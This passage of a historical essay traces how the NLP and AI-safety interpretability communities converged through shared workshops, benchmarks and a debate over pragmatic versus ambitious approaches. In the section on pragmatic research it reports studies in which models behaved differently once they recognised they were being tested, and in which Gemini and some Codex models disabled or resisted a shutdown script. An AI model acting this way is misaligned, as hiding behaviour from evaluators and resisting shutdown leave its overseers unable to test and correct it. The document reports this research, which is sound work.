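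If the preprint rule had been the main obstacle, safety-based researchers should have started to appear at NLP venues soon after the change. Nine months later, in November 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote on a slide in their BlackboxNLP talk that members of the mechanistic interpretability community "rarely attend" the workshop or ACL conferences, "despite outreach". Nine months is a short time for habits to change, and the slide gives no figures. But even if the rule explained why people chose ICLR over an ACL conference, it could not explain why so many of them chose a forum over both.

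### BlackboxNLP's invitation

The outreach began before the rule changed. In 2023 Belinkov publicly asked mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit their work to NLP venues, noting that BlackboxNLP had been the largest workshop in NLP for several years and that all the main NLP conferences had an interpretability track. He argued that even people who disagreed with other approaches should come, because "engagement through common conferences would help the community grow". The appeal fits his complaint about the Representation Engineering paper, since BlackboxNLP reviewers would have known the earlier research.

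That December the workshop, then in its sixth year, held a panel discussion on "mechanistic interpretability" at EMNLP and invited members of the safety-based community to take part. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the panel discussed the divide between the groups. By their account, Nanda's community had begun to submit papers to general machine learning conferences, but he conceded that it had not begun submitting to the specialised NLP tracks and workshops, whose aims and methods were closest to its own.

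The concession rules out the most flattering explanation for the community's absence. By the end of 2023, its members were willing to write papers, wait for reviews and travel to conferences, but they went to conferences where most of the audience worked on something else.

### Workshops with "mechanistic" in the name

The following summer, both groups met at new workshops, and the organisers put the newer community's name on them. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that academics went along with this because students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability and needed advisers, and funders wanted people to give grants to. They quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who had noticed that it was the topic that most excited people who had not yet started a doctorate.

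ICML held the first of these workshops in Vienna on 27 July 2024. Its seven organisers included Nanda and Chan from the safety-based community, and Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, whose work on neurons and interchange interventions had appeared at ACL venues. The workshop's page at ICML (2024) described the problem much as critics had, with separate threads of work in industry and academia using slightly different notation and terminology. Its reading list on activation patching began with the 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues. The organisers also asked whether mechanistic methods could win a "fair fight" against simpler baselines, including linear probes.

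The organisers accepted 93 papers. They also invited work that improved the understanding of model internals even if it was not "traditional" mech interp, whereas Casper had heard "traditional" applied to research from outside the community. Saphra and Geiger sat on the panel with Stella Biderman of the open-source research group EleutherAI and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, and Olah gave a talk by video. The organisers warned on the workshop page that submission accounts might take two weeks to approve for people without an institutional email address, so they evidently expected some authors from outside universities and companies. The day ended with an invitation-only social, a sign that some older habits remained.

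Three weeks later, on 19 August, the first New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop took place at Northeastern University in Boston. NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024) lists two senior organisers: David Bau, who had co-written the fact-editing paper with Meng, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist well known for his warnings about AI risk. They welcomed abstracts of up to 500 words on "all aspects of interpretability", including work already published. NEMI's programme included a panel on how mechanistic interpretability could help keep AI safe, with Krueger among the speakers.

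The New England meeting has since become mostly academic, and some sceptics of the label have accepted it enough to serve on the meeting's committees. In 2025 the senior committee included Jacob Andreas, who had suggested the year before that "mechanistic" mainly described an author's social network, and Najoung Kim, one of the organisers of BlackboxNLP's 2023 panel. The topics suggested by NEMI (2025) included probes and feature attribution, both of which Nanda had classed as non-mechanistic in 2022. The senior committee listed by NEMI (2026) added Saphra and Aaron Mueller, who had led the survey that starts from mediation analysis.

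That third meeting, on 14 August 2026, drew over 100 submissions and nearly 300 people, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026). Most of the universities the article names are local, but some people came from California, Britain and the Netherlands. The interpretability company Goodfire was one of the two sponsors.

The larger workshop moved in 2025 to NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference. NeurIPS (2025) listed Wiegreffe, Geiger and Nanda among the organisers. In its call for submissions, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) defined the field as using the internal states of neural networks to understand them. This is close to the broad technical definition, and it would include a plain probing study. The organisers asked for replications, critiques, datasets and teaching materials as well as new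 experiments. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), they said they would reject papers that played down serious limitations, but they welcomed inconclusive results if authors were open about them.

More than 600 people attended, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third edition at ICML 2026 in Seoul. They planned its programme partly around a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches to the field. ICML (2026) received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44.

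The ICML workshops are *non-archival*: they publish no formal proceedings, so authors can still submit the same paper to a conference. This suits people who want quick feedback. The 2024 workshop in Vienna did not take papers already accepted by a peer-reviewed venue, such as the ACL's main conference. By 2026, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) welcomed work at any stage, including papers already accepted for ICML's main programme. The policy made the workshop easier to join but did little to make papers easier to find, because papers presented only at the workshop do not appear in proceedings like those of BlackboxNLP.

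### Who has crossed over

So far, most of the researchers crossing between the two communities have been NLP researchers going to the new workshops. Geiger, Geva and Wiegreffe helped to organise them, Saphra spoke at one, and academics run the New England series almost entirely. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that the ACL and BlackboxNLP had struggled to attract the other community, whose members preferred to attend machine learning venues and create their own workshops. The new workshops are a reasonable response to the gap between the communities, and they brought together people who had rarely met. They also made it easier for safety researchers to stay away from BlackboxNLP, because they could now meet NLP researchers without going to an NLP conference.

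One exception is the study of attribution patching by Syed, Rager and Conmy, which appeared at BlackboxNLP in 2024, although Conmy worked at Google DeepMind and spoke for the field on ICML's panel that summer. The workshop suited a paper on finding circuits, and readers there would have known the older work on gradients.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a paper from the ACL's own 2026 conference, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues complain that the field has no standard way to audit its experiments. They say that people who build medical AI or autonomous systems therefore can't certify its findings and make little use of them. They describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that found both partly correct but impossible to compare because their methods were inconsistent. Fazl Barez, a co-author, had helped organise the workshop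 in Vienna.

A handful of papers can't establish a trend, and it is unclear whether BlackboxNLP has drawn many more since 2024. Its proceedings are public, so someone could find out by classifying the lead authors year by year, though people who belong to both groups would be hard to classify. The paper by Lan and colleagues is a fitting one to have crossed over, because they want researchers to develop shared guidelines by continuously reviewing one another's work. This would combine the speed of a forum with some of the discipline of peer review.

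## Joint research and a wider definition since 2024

Since 2024, researchers from both communities have organised workshops together and used the same name for their work. They could still be reading different papers or unknowingly repeating each other's experiments. Co-written papers and tests that both groups accept would be better evidence that they share more than a name.

### Why academics adopted the label

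Saphra and Wiegreffe give mostly practical reasons, including the students, the grants and the free pizza at elite universities, where student societies discussed existential risk over meals. Many academics also used the term to show they were engaging with the safety-based community, which by then accounted for much of the field's growth.

Academics could adopt the term for any of these reasons without changing their research. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that embracing it "has not fully unified these communities", although many forum posts used much the same methods as ACL papers. NLP researchers more often drew on linguistics and on automata theory, the mathematical study of simple abstract machines. The safety-based community concentrated on circuits and tended to follow Anthropic's latest publications. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven works from 2024 that followed Anthropic's 2023 report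 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They also cite seven papers on sparse representations from 2018 to 2023 to show that NLP researchers had long been interested in the subject.

A shared name can make this kind of overlap harder to notice. Someone who searches for "mechanistic interpretability" will now find recent papers from both groups and may reasonably assume they are the whole field, but most NLP papers from 2018 do not contain the phrase. Saphra and Wiegreffe also thought that current research was repeating old debates, such as whether correlations are enough and how flexible a probe can be before its results become meaningless.

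### Papers with authors from both communities

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues (2025) set out what they think the field should work on next. The contributors include Mor Geva, Atticus Geiger and David Bau, who helped organise the 2024 workshops, and Stephen Casper, who had criticised the safety-based community's insularity in 2023. Others came from safety organisations and the company Goodfire. The paper appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

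"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" describes two directions of work. In reverse engineering, a researcher starts with the parts of a network and tries to work out what each one does. In concept-based interpretability, the researcher starts with a concept and looks for the parts that represent it, as a probe does. Nanda had listed probing as non-mechanistic in 2022, so its inclusion here is a change. But Apollo Research synthesized the paper from its contributors' views, and it is easier to agree on a list of open problems than on which methods work.

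Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger, Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues presented the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) at ICML in 2025. Their co-authors included Yonatan Belinkov and Iván Arcuschin, who had done a MATS project under Nanda's team. The benchmark has two tracks and covers four tasks, including the sentences about John and Mary, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

In the first track, a method has to find the circuit for a task. It ranks a model's components or connections by importance, and the benchmark tests circuits of several sizes made from the highest-ranked ones. The basic measure is *faithfulness*:

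(circuit's score − score with everything removed) / (full model's score − score with everything removed).

In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 4 between the right and wrong answers, and removing everything reduces the difference to 0.

| Circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
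| Large | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.92 | 0.25 |

The medium circuit does better than the model it came from, which can happen if it leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely. MIB therefore reports two scores, each combining results across many circuit sizes. One rewards high faithfulness, so it favours methods that find helpful components. The other measures how far faithfulness is from 1, so it favours methods that reproduce the model's behaviour, including the parts that work against the right answer. Gradient-based attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did well in this track.

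In the second track, a method has to find where the activations represent a variable that the model might compute. For example, when a model adds 27 and 15, it might represent the 1 carried from the ones column. If a researcher replaces that representation with the one from 21 + 13, where nothing is carried, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Each swap is an interchange intervention, Geiger's test, and the score is the share of swaps that have the predicted effect. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues that is trained to find the right directions, did best. SAE features did no better than the individual numbers in the activations, which agrees with the poor results for SAEs on AxBench.

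MIB is better evidence of shared work than a list of problems, because it scores methods from both communities on the same tasks. BlackboxNLP used it for a competition in 2025. However, all three lead authors come from NLP interpretability, so the paper would still belong to that community under Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule.

The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has an even broader mix of authors. The 27 include Saphra, Geva, Hassan Sajjad and Yanai Elazar, who all have a background in NLP interpretability. They also include Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who founded the AI safety organisation LawZero. The survey is about whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

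Many popular guides started the history of language model research in 2021 or 2022, but Barez and colleagues go back to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions certain kinds of network could represent. They also compare circuit discovery with research from the 1990s on extracting finite automata from recurrent networks. A finite automaton moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. To check whether a string has an even number of 1s, it needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". The comparison fits because both kinds of research replace a network with a small, explicit mechanism. But a circuit has to identify the components responsible, while an automaton can summarise the states a network passes through without identifying them.

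Barez and colleagues write that much of this early work can count as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, and that scattered communities "increasingly converged under this term". This is gentler than Saphra and Wiegreffe's 2024 claim that the newer movement had entered NLP without engaging with the people already there. Including older researchers in the history is generous, but it also applies the newer community's name to people who never used it. The survey's section on probing is more useful to a beginner because it covers control tasks and selectivity, which Nanda's 2022 guide left out of its entry on the subject. Barez and colleagues also use colour in their literature overview to distinguish formally published work from work without peer review, so a reader can see how much of the field still depends on forum posts and company web pages.

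### From reverse engineering to any study of internals

In 2022 and 2023, members of the safety-based community usually defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering. The forum post *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?* quotes two examples. Wang and colleagues at Redwood described it as breaking a model's computation into "human-understandable components", and Nanda's paper on grokking gave a similar definition.

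Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team published in December 2025, defines mechanistic interpretability much more broadly. The term covers any work that uses a model's internals, whether weights or activations (the "mechanistic" part), to understand or explain its behaviour (the "interpretability" part). The team acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition and offers this one as useful.

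The two conditions produce four categories.

| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internals | Mechanistic interpretability | "Model internals" |
| Does not use them | Black-box interpretability | Standard machine learning |

Under the wider definition, some techniques that Nanda called non-mechanistic in 2022 count as mechanistic interpretability. A probe qualifies if it shows what a model represents, while one that monitors a chatbot for misuse belongs under "model internals". ROME is still excluded, now for the clearer reason that its purpose is to change a fact stored in a model. Hewitt and Manning's syntactic probe also qualifies, because the definition doesn't depend on who wrote a paper or how they came to the subject.

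The team also argues that the old definition no longer described its own community's work. In its view, SAEs reconstruct activations too inaccurately to count as reverse engineering, and they concern representations rather than mechanisms. Yet few people in 2024 would have denied that research on SAEs was mechanistic interpretability.

The post then widens the team's remit further, from work that is mechanistic *and* interpretability to work that is mechanistic *or* interpretability. This includes steering a model without trying to understand it, and reading its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) without looking inside the model. The researchers say that not all of this is mechanistic interpretability and that they don't much care what anyone calls it.

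According to the forum post on changed meanings, people now call the original project "ambitious mech interp", and the plain term covers what they used to call transparency techniques. So someone who wrote in 2022 that mechanistic interpretability would detect a deceptive model may have meant that a full account of the model's algorithms would detect it, which is a much stronger claim than saying a probe would.

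One commenter thought it would be "perverse" to call linear probes mechanistic when they have nothing to do with mechanisms, and wanted to reserve the term for studies of how a network computes something. When the commenter asked whether people really used the term so loosely, someone replied that they did and linked to the posters from the 2026 ICML workshop.

*Mechanistic?* had already described this broad technical meaning in 2024, so Google DeepMind did not invent it. Others prefer a narrower definition. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed one that requires a causal explanation, which a probe alone can't supply. The wider definition is fairer to earlier researchers, but readers now learn less about the evidence from the label, because a paper described as mechanistic may or may not include a causal test.

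### Pragmatic and ambitious approaches

The wider scope followed from a change of strategy. In an interview that year, summarised by Wiblin, Nanda had said that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead. His team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal and now works on problems it thinks matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. Each project should have a "North Star", the real goal, and a "proxy task", which researchers can measure today to track progress towards that goal.

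The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, and the proxy task is to suppress the effect in a current model. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

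Nanda's team applies the same standard to its own research. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring how accurately they could reconstruct activations with few active features. The researchers write that, in hindsight, they didn't know how much a better score on this measure mattered. They learned more by testing predictions. One was that classifiers built on SAE features would perform better on unfamiliar data, and it turned out to be mostly false.

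Nanda's team recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. The team used to think that looking inside was inherently more rigorous, and says it no longer does. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down while it was solving maths problems in a computer terminal. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

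*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a forum post from the same month, defends the original goal of fully understanding how networks work. As signs of progress, it cites circuits that have become simpler and more faithful, including results on "circuit sparsity", which trains a network to keep most of its weights at zero so that there are fewer connections to trace. The post also argues that knowing the mechanism can make it much easier to tell what is going on.

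The Sonnet experiment shows why that might matter. The vector for test awareness could also contain something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it might cause the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda's team raises this possibility but doubts that it explains the result. A full account of what the vector does inside the model would answer the question more directly, but nobody can yet give one for a model that large.

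A commenter on the pragmatic post objected more broadly that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful. Newton, for example, could not have predicted what mechanics would change before he had worked it out. Nanda's team concedes that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research to do. But the team thinks such work attracts too many people because researchers enjoy it. Its compromise is to explore for about two weeks and then look for an objective test of whatever has turned up. Lindsey's team, which Nanda's team holds up as a model of the pragmatic approach, is more relaxed about this and often finds the test only at the end.

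People from both communities have contributed to both approaches. Nanda's team credits Casper and Buck Shlegeris as influences, along with Christopher Potts, who helped develop interchange interventions, and Been Kim, who helped devise the sanity checks for saliency maps. The team advises trying prompts and probes first, as NLP researchers had been asking for when they complained about missing baselines. For the ambitious approach, Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that academics such as Geiger and Mueller had proposed explaining a complete causal path from input to output. This is close to what the safety-based community originally hoped to achieve by reverse engineering.

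Researchers' views on which projects are worthwhile and what counts as success probably now depend more on whether they favor pragmatic or ambitious research than on where they entered the field. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned a workshop around this split, which suggests that people disagree about it even within each community. The evidence is mainly statements by prominent people, though, and nobody has surveyed the rest of the field. Barez and colleagues also list the two approaches among six "research orientations", which include studying how models develop during training and having models interpret themselves.

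The split also leaves out some academics. The pragmatic argument starts from the aim of making AGI go well, and the team says its talk of North Stars is less relevant to people who only want to understand networks scientifically. A linguist studying how a model represents grammar, for example, may have no reason to take either side.

In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe thought that if the alignment community lost faith in mechanistic interpretability, many researchers might leave and some of the money might disappear, while other researchers continued. Nanda's team has since lost faith in the most ambitious version, but it widened its work instead of abandoning models' internals. It now relies more on probing, steering and prompting, so its methods have become more like those of NLP researchers.

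### The view from explainability

In *Unboxing the Black Box*, the explainability (XAI) researchers Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) treat mechanistic interpretability as a research programme within their own field. In XAI's usual classification, it is *post-hoc*, because it explains a model after training, and *model-specific*, because its methods depend on the model's design. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for scoring the importance of inputs, are also post-hoc but can be applied to almost any model.

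They define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. This is closer to the reverse-engineering definitions of 2022 than to Google DeepMind's newer one. Yet their classification of methods is broader than their definition, because it includes some methods that only observe a network. They note that probing existed long before mechanistic interpretability and that people now often classify it as mechanistic.

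Some people therefore suspect that "mechanistic interpretability" is a rebranding. In a 2024 social media post that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite, the investor Nathan Benaich asked whether the phrase was "a sexier way of saying interpretability". The suspicion is largely justified for probing, which has a new name but the same procedure. It is less justified for work on circuits, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka regard as the field's leading task. Attribution scores for words or pixels can't explain how one attention head uses the output of another.

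Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also write that academics have not broadly adopted the term, which seems to contradict Saphra and Wiegreffe. In the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, they found 23 works from 2024 on mechanistic interpretability and machine learning, compared with 960 on interpretable machine learning. They warn that such searches leave out forum posts and papers on similar work under another name. The two accounts probably describe different groups of academics. NLP researchers at the main AI conferences had adopted the label by 2024, but researchers who explain medical models with SHAP had little reason to.

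Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's history of the field relies on Saphra and Wiegreffe but is less careful. It presents AI safety as the common goal of the two communities, whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe described shared curiosity and social responsibility and attributed the concern about catastrophic risk mainly to one side. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also say that the clash led to a productive dialogue in which the groups began to integrate their methods. MIB supports this, though it shows only that some people did so.

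### Remaining separation and common standards

Transformer's 2025 article on insularity covered AI safety as a whole, but it offers some evidence about where new researchers come from. Applications to MATS had grown about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. Saphra told the magazine that safety was also a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which had plenty of students. A newcomer can therefore learn interpretability through MATS or in a computer science department, and may never need both.

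Several readers thought the article was out of date. One claimed in a comment on Transformer's website that most MATS scholars now publish at a main conference, which is plausible, but gave no figures. Another asked whether academia would do any better in a fair comparison. This is a good question, because specialists in most fields mainly read each other's work.

Nobody seems to have measured how often the two interpretability communities write papers together, but *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) offers a comparison from two related fields. It found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and that 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between the two, so the link depended on a small number of people.

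Interpretability may have a similar weakness. Geiger helped to organise the Vienna workshop, contributed to the list of open problems and co-led MIB. Geva worked on the workshop, the list and the 2026 survey, and Bau worked on the list, MIB and the New England meetings. Their involvement made much of the joint work possible, but because the same people worked on several of the projects, those projects are weaker evidence of a general merger than projects by different people would be.

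Lan and colleagues want common standards that don't depend on knowing the right people. Their ACL paper was prompted by two conflicting studies of small networks that had learned to combine permutations, or ways of reordering a list. One study concluded that the network represented permutations as matrices and multiplied them, and the other that it sorted them into subsets called cosets. Both had passed peer review before a third study found each partly right.

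The proposal has three parts.

1. An online platform would collect replications, negative results, criticism and partial findings, which currently end up in forum comments, social media threads and private messages.
2. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines that anyone could propose to revise, much as people edit Wikipedia.
3. Auditors would trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, so that they could see what else is in doubt when one of them fails.

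Their example guidelines draw on lessons from every group in the dispute. For probes, they cite Belinkov's warning against mistaking correlation for causation and recommend a causal intervention as the next step. For activation patching, they cite Zhang and Nanda's finding that results can depend on the choice of corrupted prompt and advise trying several kinds. They also recommend the checks on random models and scrambled labels that Adebayo and colleagues introduced for saliency maps. A circuit should have no unnecessary components, which an auditor can test by removing them one at a time and checking that the circuit then matches the model less well.

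Lan and colleagues cite precedents such as MIAME, which specifies what biologists must report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once. They want the guidelines to set minimum requirements and warn that passing a checklist doesn't make a study correct. This caution is sensible because pragmatic and ambitious researchers would disagree about much of what a stricter standard should require.

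The plan is still a proposal, and six of its seven authors have ties to one company, Martian. They describe the platform as similar to LessWrong but with extra functions, and acknowledge that it would be of little use without active participants. NLP researchers mostly stayed away from LessWrong, and the safety-based community mostly stayed away from BlackboxNLP, so a new site would have to attract people who have so far preferred their own venues. One advantage over both is that researchers could publish failed replications there, which they have little reason to write up for a conference or a popular forum.
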